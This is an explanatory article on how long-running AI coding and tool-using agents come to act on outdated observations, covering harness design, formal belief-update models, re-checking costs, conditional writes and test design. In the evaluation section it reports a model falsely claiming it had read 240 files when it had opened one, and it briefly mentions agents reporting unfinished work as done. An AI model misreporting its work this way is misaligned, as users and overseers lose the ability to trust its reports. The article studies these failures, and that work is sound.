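# Outdated beliefs about the environment in long-running AI agents

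## How an agent comes to hold an outdated picture of its environment

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. Its environment is what those tools let it read or act on, such as files, programs, databases, messages and web pages. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can take hundreds of steps on a single task. During that time the environment keeps changing, partly through the agent's own work, while the agent goes on reasoning from text it collected earlier, so its beliefs can become outdated. A belief here is whatever the agent takes to be true of the environment, judging by its actions, statements or internal activations; the term doesn't imply inner experience. An agent with an outdated belief may give a wrong answer, overwrite a colleague's correction, or report a job as finished when it isn't.

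### The loop, the context and the harness

Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, describes how Codex runs the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The user's request goes into a text called the prompt. The model reads the prompt and either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the surrounding software runs the command and appends the output to the prompt, and the model rereads the whole prompt and responds again. The cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for the instruction "fix the failing tests", in which the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again.

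The harness is the software around the model that runs the tool calls and decides what text the model sees. That text is the context, and it includes the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and their results. Each tool result is an observation, a record of part of the environment at the moment of the call. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, as Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains, so the harness sends the full context again every time. Anything the agent has learned about this particular environment has to be in the context or somewhere a tool can fetch it.

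The context cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text per request, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). One way for the harness to make room is to clear old tool results. In the version described in Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing starts by default once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces each older result with a placeholder. The other common way is compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the context with a shorter summary. The model usually writes the summary, and according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the harness can keep the latest turns word for word.

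In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a summary of a few short paragraphs replaces some fifty exchanges about the files in a directory. The summary records, among other things, that the agent has analysed 52 files, that it found three deprecated dependencies and that test coverage is 67%. The coverage figure was presumably right when the agent obtained it, but the next edit to the code may change it, and the summary does not include the time of the measurement or the command that produced it.

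Clearing removes text according to its age, and compaction keeps what the summarising model selects as important. Neither checks whether the text it keeps is still true. The main criticism of current practice in *StateTape* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is that a harness that uses only the text of the history can keep records that an edit has made false and drop others that are still true.

### A tool result is a record of one moment

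*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes tool observations as snapshots. The things they record may keep changing out of the agent's sight, and by default nothing refreshes the observations because of how harnesses build the context. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the old prompt, unchanged. Bolin explains that this is deliberate because the provider can reuse its earlier computation for an identical beginning, whereas a change near the top forces the model to process everything after it again. Even when the agent's working directory changes mid-conversation, Codex adds a new message and leaves the earlier one as it was. Claude Code likewise leaves the copy of a source file in the conversation unchanged if a user edits the file after the agent has read it.

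Developers who use recent Claude models have another reason not to change old text. These models can build on their reasoning from earlier turns only if everything before that reasoning stays the same, so Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* tells developers to "only add to a conversation".

Agents usually aren't told when their environment changes, but there are exceptions. Claude Code adds a note when a file that the agent read earlier changes on disk. The note goes at the end of the context while the old copy remains further up, and the model has to connect the two. The same documentation lists no such note for a database row or a web page. The editing tool, which replaces one exact string with another, provides another safeguard. Anthropic specifies that an edit goes through only if the old string matches the file's current content, so an agent can't replace a passage that is no longer there.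 This check doesn't help when an agent answers a question from an old read or edits one file based on what another file used to contain.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the basic error with an agent that maintains the code of a small online shop. The shop ships orders for free if their total is at least a threshold set in a configuration file. The agent reads the file and finds that FREE_SHIPPING_THRESHOLD is set to 100, and the harness appends this result to the context. Then an edit outside the agent's view lowers the threshold to 50, but the context still contains the old line. When the agent has to answer whether an order of 60 qualifies for free shipping, it compares 60 with 100 and answers no, although the order meets the current threshold of 50.

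The agent's arithmetic is fine and so is its understanding of the rule. Its premise has expired. The line with 100 has become a stale observation: it is still in the context but no longer matches the environment state, which is how the files, services and pages actually are at that moment. The agent could have avoided the error if it had re-observed, that is, if it had read the file again before it answered. (Liu and colleagues built a system, Concord, that repairs such records inside the context.)

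The outdated threshold changes the answer only for orders from 50 up to just under 100, such as the order of 60 here. An order of 40 fails under both thresholds and an order of 120 passes under both, so the agent would have given the correct answer from the wrong figure, and nobody would have noticed.

### Four routes to a wrong picture

The shop's agent went wrong because of an outside change, which is a change made by someone or something other than the agent. A second agent may update a file that the first has read, a developer may correct a setting by hand, or another program may alter a database. A single command can also change a whole project. Programmers keep parallel versions of a project, called branches. When a user switches branches during a Claude Code session, the files become those of the new branch but the conversation history stays the same, so every earlier file read may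 describe the wrong version. Some outside changes are announced to the agent. In the *SWE-Touch* benchmark (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user edits the code that an agent is working on and sends it a message about the edit. An outside change that nobody tells the agent about is a silent change.

Even an agent working alone in a workspace can make its own earlier observations false by editing. Yu and colleagues describe each record in the context as a claim with a timestamp, which was true when the agent made the observation but which a later edit can make false. In their example, an agent reads a function called load_config, which loads a program's settings through a helper that parses JSON. It then rewrites the function to parse YAML instead and to raise an error when a setting is missing. The agent's earlier read of load_config is now stale, but it remains in the context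 and shows a version that never raises that error. The agent also now needs to see start_server, a function it has never read, because start_server calls load_config and must handle the new error.

The agent can also lose track of a fact or a past action even when the environment has not changed. Suppose an agent that manages orders emails a supplier early in a long task, and a later compaction leaves the email out of the summary. The email is still in the outbox, but the agent no longer has it in context and writes to the supplier again. Anthropic's standard instructions for summaries guard against this by telling the model to err on the side of including information "that would prevent duplicate work or repeated mistakes". The same documentation lists tasks that need precise recall of early details, or exact state across many variables, as less suitable for compaction. An agent can lose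 a fact without any summary too, when the fact is still somewhere in a very long context but the model fails to use it.

The last route is for an agent to assume that an action worked when it failed. Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, so an environment variable (a named setting that programs read when they start) that the agent exports in one command is gone in the next. An agent that does not know this will run its program as though the setting were in force. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that issues a command to turn off the lights, which stay on because of a network delay or a system error. "Outdated" fits such a belief only loosely, because the agent updated its picture to include a change that never happened. To prevent one error of this kind, when Claude Code moves a slow command to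 the background, it tells the model that any change of directory inside that command will not carry over, "so Claude doesn't act on a directory change that didn't happen", in Anthropic's words.

These cases differ in where the correct information is. After a silent change, it exists only in the environment, so the agent has to call a tool to get it. After the agent's own edit, it is usually already in the context because the agent wrote the new text, but the old version is there too, and the agent may rely on it instead. After a compaction, it may still be in the environment or in the trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and observations. Claude Code, for example, saves this record to a file. After a failed action, it may be in an error message that the agent overlooked, or it may not be in the context until the agent checks.

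### Three failures that can produce the same mistake

Suppose the shop's agent never looks at the configuration file again. Nothing in its context contradicts the figure of 100, so "no" is the correct conclusion from that text. Not checking again can be reasonable, because every check requires a tool call and adds text to the context, and most files have not changed since the agent last read them.

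Now suppose that the agent opens the file and the tool returns 50, but the agent doesn't update its belief and still answers no. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure in agents that carry out household tasks in text-based simulations. An agent receives an observation that there is a knife on the table, reasons that "I still need to find a knife", and searches for one. The paper attributes such lapses to "belief inertia", in which an expectation the agent forms when it acts persists after an observation contradicts it. It also points to a common agent design in which the harness appends every action and observation to a history, and the model has to infer the current state from that history at each step. The context therefore contains no explicit statement of the agent's current beliefs that could be corrected.

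*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) describes a related weakness in LightMem, a memory system. LightMem keeps old and new entries side by side and has no reliable way to decide which the agent should act on. For example, a newer entry about Austin does not replace an older one about Seattle, and a question that assumes Seattle is still correct can cause the system to retrieve the old entry.

In the remaining case, the agent reads the file and correctly reports that the threshold is 50, but then fails to act on it correctly. For example, it might leave a notice on the checkout page that promises free shipping from 100. Tan and colleagues distinguish two forms of this error in coding agents whose user has made an edit that conflicts with the task. Even when it knows what the file contains, an agent may defer to the user's code although the task cannot succeed with it, or it may revise the code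 without rechecking the behaviour that the edit affected. This error is not always easy to tell apart from a failure to update. Chao and colleagues report that new evidence can be visible to an agent and still not constrain a later task. One could say that such an agent updated and then ignored the update, or that it updated only for answering direct questions.

An agent can hold an outdated belief about a file because it did not reread the file after a change, or because it read the new value and carried on as before. A wrong final result does not show which failure occurred, and a remedy for one may be useless for the other. For example, a notice that the file has changed gives the agent a reason to look again, but this helps little if the agent has already read the new value.

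### Why length matters

A longer task gives other people and programs more time to change the environment. An agent can usually act safely on an observation that is a few seconds old, but this is much less safe after several hours of work in a shared repository. The context may not clearly show how old the observation is.

An agent that does more work also makes more edits. Yu and colleagues argue that stale records accumulate with each edit unless the harness removes or rebuilds them, and that this buildup depends more on the number of edits than on the number of steps. An agent that only reads during a long session accumulates almost none of this kind of staleness.

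Models also become less accurate at recalling information as the context grows, a tendency that engineers call context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes this partly to the architecture, in which every token can attend to every other, so that n tokens form n² pairs, and partly to training data, in which short texts are more common than long ones. The old threshold and the new one may both be in the context, thousands of lines apart, and the model has to find the right one. If the harness compacts the context to reduce this problem, a long task will need compaction more than once. Each later summary then draws on the one before it, so a detail remains only if every summary includes it.

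Elapsed time, the number of edits and the number of tokens in context do not always increase together. While an agent waits two hours for a build to finish, other people may change the environment, but the agent makes no edits and adds hardly any text to its context. If an agent instead makes thirty edits in ten minutes, other people have little time to change anything, but its context fills with code it has since replaced.

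## Formal models of stale information and of when to look again

Control theorists, chip designers and database engineers had formal models of outdated information long before language-model agents existed. Recent papers on agents borrow from all three fields. Some measure the time since the agent last looked, while others count the edits it has made since then.

### The belief update

The standard model of acting without seeing the whole environment is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) sets out for language-model agents. A POMDP has a set of possible environment states, a set of actions and a set of observations. Its two probability tables are T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and Z(o | s′, a), the probability that the agent then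 observes o. It also has a reward function, a discount factor for later rewards and a starting distribution over states.

The agent never sees the state itself. It carries forward b(s), the probability of each state given everything it has done and observed so far. A belief in this sense is a full set of probabilities and not a single opinion such as "the threshold is 100". After each action and observation the agent updates it in two steps:

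Prediction: p(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Correction: b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · p(s′) / Σₓ Z(o | x, a) · p(x)

The prediction step accounts for how the environment may have changed since the last update. The correction step then weights each state by how likely the new observation would be in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the online shop example, with invented numbers, the free-shipping threshold is either 100 or 50. The agent has just read that it is 100, and at each later step there is a 1% chance that somebody lowers it to 50. After 20 steps without another look, prediction has reduced the probability that the threshold is 100 from 1 to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The agent then finds a log entry for an order of 60 that shipped free. Such an entry turns up with probability 0.9 if the threshold is 50, and with probability 0.05 if it is 100, because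 staff occasionally waive the charge. Correction multiplies each threshold's probability by the probability of the entry, which gives 0.18 × 0.9 for 50 and 0.82 × 0.05 for 100. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the probability that the threshold is 50 is about 80%.

An agent that skips prediction still gives 100 a probability of 1 when it reads the log entry. It gives the alternative a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood leaves zero, so no amount of indirect evidence can change its belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that leaving out the prediction step gives wrong results whenever the state can change, and that an earlier version of their own algorithm left it out by accident.

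An ordinary harness does neither, so after twenty steps the line with 100 reads exactly as it did at first. The model has to do any discounting for age itself, from scratch at every request. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that longer prompts and reflection loops "accumulate text" but "do not accumulate probability mass". They add that a model responds to surface form, so two histories that justify the same probabilities can lead to different actions because they differ in order, length or formatting.

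One objection, which they partly concede, is that the full history contains everything needed to compute the belief, so a capable model could decide to distrust an old reading. Their argument shows only that the usual design does not guarantee an update. Experiments are needed to measure how often models update anyway.

Their remedy computes the probabilities in a separate program and shows the model only the result. They tested it on a textbook puzzle and a simulated network attack, where the two tables are known in advance. Nobody has such tables for a software repository or a company's inbox. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agent tasks in general. The dynamics and the ideal way to summarise the history are unknown, so standard agents condition on the whole history as text. Most real agents therefore cannot run the POMDP as it stands, although it describes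 what a correct update would look like.

### Two definitions of staleness

Liu and colleagues test for staleness by comparison with a fresh read. If oᵢ is the observation that the agent got by reading a resource R at step i, then at a later step j:

stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ is in the context at step j, and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

They call a context incoherent as soon as it holds one stale observation. A failure also requires the agent to treat the old observation as current and produce an output that contradicts the fresh read. The shop agent's lucky answer about an order of 120 therefore comes from an incoherent context but is not a failure.

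Yu and colleagues formalize their idea of a record as a timestamped claim. A record consists of a text, a referent (the part of the repository the text is about) and the step at which it entered the context. The claim, φ, is a yes-or-no test on repository states, and the record is stale once φ is false of the current state.

These definitions can disagree. If somebody adds a comment at the top of the shop's configuration file, a fresh read of the whole file returns different text, so under Liu and colleagues' formula the old observation is stale even though the threshold in it is still correct. Yu and colleagues give an example of the opposite. A function called read_config calls load, and an edit elsewhere in the module changes the import so that load parses YAML instead of JSON. A fresh read of read_config would return identical text, but the record no longer describes what the function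 does.

Comparison with a fresh read works for almost any resource, including a web page or a database row, but it requires an extra read. Yu and colleagues can identify suspect records from the log of the agent's own edits, with no extra reads. To do this, they have to assume that the truth of a record about code depends only on the text of the functions or classes it covers and on what these call. They acknowledge that this assumption fails when behaviour changes through something outside any function, such as a constant defined at the top of a module. A shop's code would have this problem if it kept FREE_SHIPPING_THRESHOLD in such a constant. Their tracking covers reads, edits and test results, but not statements in the agent's own earlier messages.

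Some authors use "stale" to mean only that an observation is old. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) applies the word to any observation older than a fixed number of turns, and says that it may still be useful. Results about observations that are "stale" in this sense do not show what happens when an observation is false.

### How stale text accumulates

Yu and colleagues claim that stale records build up. Formally, if Sₜ is the set of stale records at step t and the harness leaves the records unchanged, then Sₜ ⊆ Sₜ₊₁. This rests on the premise that only the agent's own writes change the repository. It also requires that no write makes a false record true again, a condition the paper does not state.

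If a developer changes the environment, records in the agent's context can become false even while the agent is only reading, so the number of the agent's edits no longer measures how much of its context is stale. The set of stale records may still grow steadily, but the harness cannot track this growth from the agent's own writes.

The formula itself fails when an agent undoes an edit. Suppose an agent reads a function, rewrites it, sees the tests fail and restores the old version. The rewrite made the original read false, but the restoration makes it true again, so that read leaves the stale set. Anything the agent read between the rewrite and the restoration may now be stale. The claim is best read as a description of work with few reversals and no other writers.

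Within those limits, the paper proves that the total number of falsified tokens sent grows at least with the square of the number of writes. Suppose each of W writes falsifies at least δ tokens still in the context, and the harness removes nothing. Since every request carries the whole context, the tokens falsified by the first write are sent with the result of that write and again after each later one, W times in all. Those falsified by the second write are sent W − 1 times, and so on, down to once for the last write. The total is at least δW(W + 1)/2 tokens.

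If each write makes 300 tokens in the context stale, the context holds 9,000 stale tokens after 30 writes. Counting one request per write, the harness has by then sent 300 × 30 × 31 / 2 = 139,500 stale tokens to the model. After 60 writes, the stale text in the context has doubled to 18,000 tokens, while the total sent has risen almost fourfold to 549,000. Requests that only read or run tests add to this total.

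The result depends on δ being above zero for every write, but an edit that only adds a new function usually falsifies nothing the agent has read. The total also measures exposure rather than error, since a model may receive the old version of a function thirty times and use the new one every time.

### When another look is worth its cost

The prediction step shows that confidence in an old reading should fall with time. A small calculation turns this into a rule for when to look again. Suppose that changes to a file arrive at random with a constant average rate r. The probability that none has arrived after a time t is exp(−rt), so the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−rt). Let L be the loss if the agent acts on outdated content and c the cost of reading the file again. Acting without a look has an expected loss of L(1 − exp(−rt)), so the agent should re-observe when

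L(1 − exp(−rt)) > c

or, solved for time, when t exceeds −ln(1 − c/L) / r.

In a made-up example, a file changes on average once in ten hours (r = 0.1 per hour), a mistake causes 60 minutes of rework and a read takes half a minute. The ratio c/L is then 1/120, and the critical time is about 0.084 hours, or 5 minutes. The chance that the file has changed by then is under 1%, but a read is already worthwhile because fixing a mistake takes 120 times as long. If a mistake causes only 10 minutes of rework, the agent can wait about 31 minutes.

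The rate r should include only changes that would alter what the agent does. If one change in ten is relevant, the effective rate in the illustration falls to 0.01 per hour and the critical time rises to about 50 minutes.

The formula also treats every change as permanent. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, model facts that can change back, such as a path that closes and reopens. If a fact leaves its recorded value at rate λ and returns at rate μ, the probability that the record is wrong at a time t after a check is

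λ / (λ + μ) · (1 − exp(−(λ + μ)t))

When μ = 0, this reduces to the simple formula. If a fact becomes true again at the same rate as it stops being true, the probability approaches one half as the agent waits longer.

Their value for a check is the smaller of qℓ and (1 − q)g, where q is the probability that a remembered item is wrong, ℓ is the loss from using a wrong item, and g is the benefit the agent gives up by leaving a correct item unused. A check is worth little when q is near zero, which agrees with the simple rule. It is also worth little when q is near one, because the agent can drop the item without checking it. The agent can drop a remembered tip about a shortcut this way, but the shop's agent can't drop its threshold because it needs one to answer at all.

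Estimating r is the harder problem. Wu and colleagues tested several schedules with an 8-billion-parameter model in a simulated world of sites and paths, where facts flipped without notice. A policy that rechecked facts at intervals based on published half-lives succeeded on 68.3% of the relevant steps when those half-lives were roughly right, but on only 46.7% when the simulated facts changed at quite different rates. Their own scheduler, which adjusts its estimates using what the agent happens to observe, stayed between 66.5% and 69.7% across a tenfold range of rates. An agent with no limit on rechecks spent 70.7% of its steps on them and finished 4.5 percentage points behind the scheduler, whose rechecks were capped. The simulation uses the same two-value model as the equations, so these margins may not carry over to real repositories.

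The cost c includes more than the time a read takes. In experiments from *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), a refresh lowered the success rate by 9.0 percentage points when the agent's observations were accurate and raised it by 13.4 points when they lagged two steps behind. An unnecessary refresh can evidently divert an agent from a plan that was working. The experiments also included a refresh that queried the environment but hid the answer from the agent. It rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued, so an improvement after a refresh doesn't prove that the new information caused it.

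In the early 1990s, researchers studied a closely related trade-off in the Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent carries tiles to holes while objects appear and disappear. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette presented it in *Introducing the Tileworld*. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which carry out a plan before they reconsider it, with cautious ones, which reconsider often. It found that commitment can improve an agent's performance in a changing world.

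In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack replicated this in a richer Tileworld with 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. Its lead was small in slow worlds, where few new options came up and there was enough time to consider them. The lead grew as the world sped up and left less time to deliberate. Beyond a certain speed it shrank again, because an agent that could complete only a few tasks lost more by ignoring a good new one. The difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings.

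The Tileworld agents perceived changes and had to decide whether to stop and think about them. A language-model agent usually doesn't perceive a silent change until it calls a tool, so looking takes effort beyond that of reconsidering. Pollack's result covers only the effort of reconsidering, so it doesn't establish that coding agents should be bold.

### Invalidation instead of guessing

The agent has to estimate r because nobody tells it when something changes. Processor designers removed the need for such estimates. Each core of a modern processor keeps private copies of parts of the shared memory in its cache, and a write by one core can make another core's copy outdated. In *Token Coherence*, Parakhin (2026) summarises the textbook requirement, called cache coherence: every read must return the value most recently written to that location, and all cores must see writes to the same location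 in the same order.

The MESI protocol gives each core's copy of a value one of four states. Modified means the core has changed the value and main memory still has the old one. Exclusive means the core has the only copy and it matches main memory. Shared means several cores may hold valid copies. Invalid means the core must fetch the value again before using it. When one core writes, the protocol marks the other copies Invalid, and each of the other cores fetches the new value only if it needs it. Parakhin applies the scheme to agents that work on shared documents, with a coordinator that sends out the invalidations. The main aim is to save tokens, but the design also limits how many steps an agent can work from an outdated copy.

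The analogy has limits. A coordinator can send an invalidation only for a write reported to it, and a developer who edits a file by hand or a company that changes its website does not report the change. Hardware also prevents a core from using an Invalid cache line, whereas a model can still read an old file listing in its context unless the harness deletes it. Parakhin answers a version of this objection by pointing out that modern agents fetch documents through tools when they need them. That helps with the next fetch but leaves the old copy in the conversation.

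### The gap between checking and acting

Even when an agent looks at the right time, the environment can change before it acts, because the model first has to read the result, reason and write out the next tool call. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average of 6.5 seconds between observation and action for agents that operate a desktop computer. They define a stale action as one that was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid on the screen when the agent executes it.

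The gap also limits how much looking again can help. If the fresh reading is g old when the agent acts, and the old reading would have been t old, looking again reduces the expected loss by L(exp(−rg) − exp(−rt)). A gap of 6.5 seconds hardly matters for a configuration file that changes every few hours. For a price that changes once a second on average, the fresh reading has about a 0.15% chance of still being current after the same gap, so looking again gains almost nothing.

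Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. Checking later shortens the gap between the check and the write but cannot close it, because as long as the two are separate operations, someone else's write can fall between them. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) forced changes into that gap in a database, and the rate of unsafe writes was 45.5% both with a separate check and with no check.

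The gap closes only if the check and the write are atomic, meaning that no other operation can come between them. The agent can send a condition with its write, for example "set this record to approved if its version is still 17", and the database tests the condition and applies the change as one step. Processors provide this through the compare-and-swap instruction, and web services through the If-Match header. A lock that the agent holds from check to write has the same effect, since it prevents anyone else from changing the record.

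Optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson described in 1981, builds on conditional writes. Transactions run without locks, and at the end of each one the system checks whether the data it relied on has changed. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) adapts this for agents that edit the same files. Each file has a version number that increases with every write, and the system accepts an agent's edit only if the versions of the files the agent has read are still current. Otherwise, it rejects the edit and returns the current text and a list of changes.

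The condition has to cover everything the agent relied on. Suppose the shop's agent reads the threshold in the configuration file and then writes a notice based on it on the checkout page. A version check on the checkout page will pass even if the threshold has changed, because nobody has touched that page. *S-Bus* (2026) makes this criticism of the version tags that web servers use. Checking all the files the agent has read, as the file-editing system does, solves this for files under one system's control, but not for a fact the agent found on somebody else's website.

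A condition can also be too strict. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent reads that a data snapshot is validated at version 17 and is about to promote it. A version check blocks the write if the version has since risen to 18. The block is right if a failed validation raised the version, but too strict if an audit note did, because the snapshot is still fit for promotion. A condition that tests the relevant fact directly ("validation has passed") distinguishes these cases, provided its writer thought of every fact that matters.

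Agents make this problem worse because they read so much. *CoAgent* (2026) argues that most overlaps between what one agent has read and what another writes are harmless, such as a new line in a log file that the agent once scanned. Even then, classical optimistic control would throw away all of the agent's work and start again. The paper proposes that the agent should judge whether the change affects its plan and redo only the actions that depended on the old value. Before making each write, the system also records how to reverse it, so that writes that took effect in the wrong order can be undone. This works for a configuration change but not for an email already sent to a supplier.

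## How a test can show that an agent acted on old information

After its environment changes, an agent can fail for reasons other than old information. It might have failed the unchanged task too, or it might have checked the environment again and then made an unrelated mistake. The change may also have made the task impossible. Evaluators can use five signals to tell these cases apart, but no single signal rules out every other explanation.

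### Five signals and what they miss

In matched runs, the same agent attempts the same task with and without a change to the environment. If it succeeds less often with the change, over enough repeated runs to rule out chance, the change did harm. The comparison does not show how the change did harm, and it measures only the effect of what differs between the runs. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that book clinic appointments or approve insurance claims in simulated workplace software, where a value changes after the agent has seen it. In its main comparisons, the value changes in both runs, but the agent gets more information before it commits in one of them. The difference in results therefore measures how much the information helps, not how much the change hurts. Extra control runs can rule out other explanations. For example, Tan and colleagues make a harmless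 edit to test whether any interruption would lower the score.

An output that matches the old value is more specific evidence if other mistakes would not produce the same output. "No" is a poor signal in the shop example because an agent could arrive at it in many ways. A better question is how much more a customer with 40 in the basket has to spend to get free shipping. The answer is 60 under the old threshold and 10 under the new one, and any other number points to a different mistake. In the insurance task, the correct payment is the claim minus the deductible, capped at the current policy limit. The old and new limits lead to different payments only if the claim minus the deductible is above the lower of the two limits, so a small claim cannot reveal an outdated limit. Even a clear match with the old value does not show whether the agent never looked again or looked and kept its old belief.

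Some tests check only whether the answer is correct. In a 40-task benchmark, Liu and colleagues alter a document before the agent starts and restore the original text once the agent has read the altered version. They count the agent as recovered if it gives the original answer. The questions come from HotpotQA, a public question set based on Wikipedia, so a model might know the original answer from its training and give it without rereading the document.

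The log of tool calls shows whether the agent reread an item after it changed and before using its value. In ten insurance runs without extra information, Claude Sonnet 5 requested the policy again only once and applied the old limit nine times. Claude Opus 5 requested it again in all ten and approved every claim correctly. But an agent that never rereads an item may still learn the new value from an error message or a search result, and a second read does not prove that the model took in the result. Kadu and colleagues distinguish between the application serving a page, the model receiving it and the model understanding it, and their logs can establish only the first two.

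Programs that classify logged actions also make mistakes. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found that their detector missed some file paths after an agent had changed directory. Fixing the detector changed the results for 19 runs.

An evaluator can also compare the environment's final state with the state the task requires. This catches an agent that reports success without having changed anything. But a wrong final state can have many causes, and an agent can reach the right state using an outdated figure or after a lot of wasted work.

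The remaining signal is the agent's belief. An evaluator can ask the agent what it believes or estimate the belief from internal activations, as Wang and colleagues did for agents that neglected a new observation. What an agent says about its own work can be badly wrong. In a case from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 told the user that it had read all 240 proof files in full, but the transcript shows that it had opened one. *STALE* tests each updated fact with a direct question, a question that wrongly presupposes the old fact, and a task that depends on the new one, because an agent can answer the direct question correctly and still fail the task. Asking in the middle of a run may also prompt the agent to check something it would otherwise have left alone.

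### A worked example

Suppose an agent solves 80 tasks in an unchanged environment. The evaluator repeats them with a silent change in each, and the agent fails 20, so its success rate on these tasks drops from 100% to 75%. The tool log and the outputs divide the failures as follows:

| Failed runs | Read the item again after the change? | Output | Probable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | No | Matches the old value | Did not look again |
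| 5 | Yes | Matches the old value | Looked but kept the old value |
| 3 | Yes | Uses the new value, but wrongly | Updated, then blundered |

A second agent could also fail 20 tasks, but with 3 runs in the top row, 5 in the middle and 12 at the bottom. Both agents score 75%, so their scores can't be used to predict which would gain more if the evaluator added a notice that the item has changed. If the notice led to success in every run where the agent had not looked again, the first agent would rise to 72 of 80 tasks, or 90%, and the second only to 63, or 79%.

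The evaluator needs both the log and the outputs. The first agent's 12 and 5 runs look the same in the outputs, because all 17 match the old value, and the 5 look the same as the 3 in the log. Even with both sources, the evaluator cannot tell why the 5 runs went wrong. The agent may have failed to register the new value, or registered it and then copied the old one from an earlier draft. Evidence about what the agent believed could help distinguish these explanations.

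Some of the 20 failures may also have nothing to do with the change. The evaluator chose these 80 tasks because the agent had solved them once, but the agent might not solve all of them again. If it fails 4 in a second run without the change, the change accounts for a net loss of about 16 tasks.

The 60 successes are also worth checking. Suppose that in 10 of them the agent never reread the item and passed because the old and new values lead to the same result. The agent then relied on old information without rereading the item in at least 22 runs, only 12 of which failed.

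### What a fair test requires

The test works only if the agent reads a value before it changes and needs that value afterwards. If the value changes before the first read, the agent sees only the new value, and its observation never becomes stale. In the system by Kadu and colleagues, the application must first show the old value. The agent's next relevant request then triggers the change, which can happen only once. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026), which studies hostile text planted in an agent's environment, likewise records whether the planted text appeared in the tool results that the model saw. A run in which the agent never saw the relevant text can't show how well the agent copes with it.

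Evaluators also have to decide in advance how to count runs in which the change never happened. Kadu and colleagues counted them as failures in the insurance task but replaced them in the clinic task.

The agent must also be able to discover the change with its tools, and the task must remain solvable. A shop agent that has lost access to the configuration file can't fairly be blamed for using the old threshold. Kadu and colleagues keep the original source accessible and run a scripted solution on every generated case to confirm that an agent could still succeed. They also run deliberately limited scripts to make sure the test can expose the intended weakness.

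Replaying one saved solution is weaker evidence. Shahriyar and colleagues found that in 32 of 96 small simulated cases, the saved solution failed even though another approved route still completed the task. In 16 others, it worked even though the edit had changed which outcomes counted as success.

An agent can be able to discover a change but have no particular reason to look for it. The insurance instructions mention the policy in force at approval, which may prompt the agent to check, but the clinic instructions contain no such hint. A failure in the clinic task therefore shows what the agent does by default, not that it ignored an instruction or a known update.

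Finally, a test must include cases in which nothing relevant has changed, and count unnecessary checks in those cases as errors. Otherwise, an agent that rereads everything before every action would do well despite all the wasted reads. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) averages accuracy on cases that call for a tool with accuracy on cases that don't, so an agent that always checks gets only 50%.

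Needless checks are harder to identify. In *CARE-PO* (2026), a judge model marks a tool call as redundant if the agent could have left it out or merged it with a neighbouring one. One category covers calls whose tool, arguments and result closely match those of an earlier call. A second read of an unchanged file fits this description even when the risk of a change was high enough to justify the read. Tests with changing environments would be fairer if they judged each check by what the agent knew at the time.

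*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) includes a series of tasks whose instructions tell the agent to reuse stored details without looking them up again unnecessarily, unless ordinary tool results show that they are out of date. The destination folder changes without notice before the seventh task. In the ninth, GPT-5.5 checks again, corrects the folder and keeps five details that are still valid. It makes five later deliveries without looking the details up again.

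### Stale instruction files and hidden costs

Mehtiyev and colleagues show how much a success rate can leave out. They studied AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, which give coding agents instructions for testing a project, finding its code and making routine changes. From each of three active open-source projects, they took one line that had been correct until the code changed: a test command, the location of a source file, and a procedure for adding a component. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then worked on 22 bug-fixing tasks with the line left stale, corrected or removed. With five to seven repeats, this produced 732 trajectories.

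The stale line did not reduce how often the agents fixed the bug. They fixed it in 242 of 244 runs with the stale line, 240 of 244 with the corrected line and 242 of 244 with no line. In four of the tasks, Sonnet produced the same code change in all 15 of its runs.

However, the tool calls show that agents given the stale test command used its outdated path in 78 of 80 runs. The folder no longer existed, so the test program found no tests and exited with an error. But the agents had passed its output through a second command to shorten it, and the shell reported the success of that second command. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests. Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls per task with the stale command and 5.8 with the correct one. This comparison was exploratory, and the study found no clear difference in total calls for Haiku or for the other two lines.

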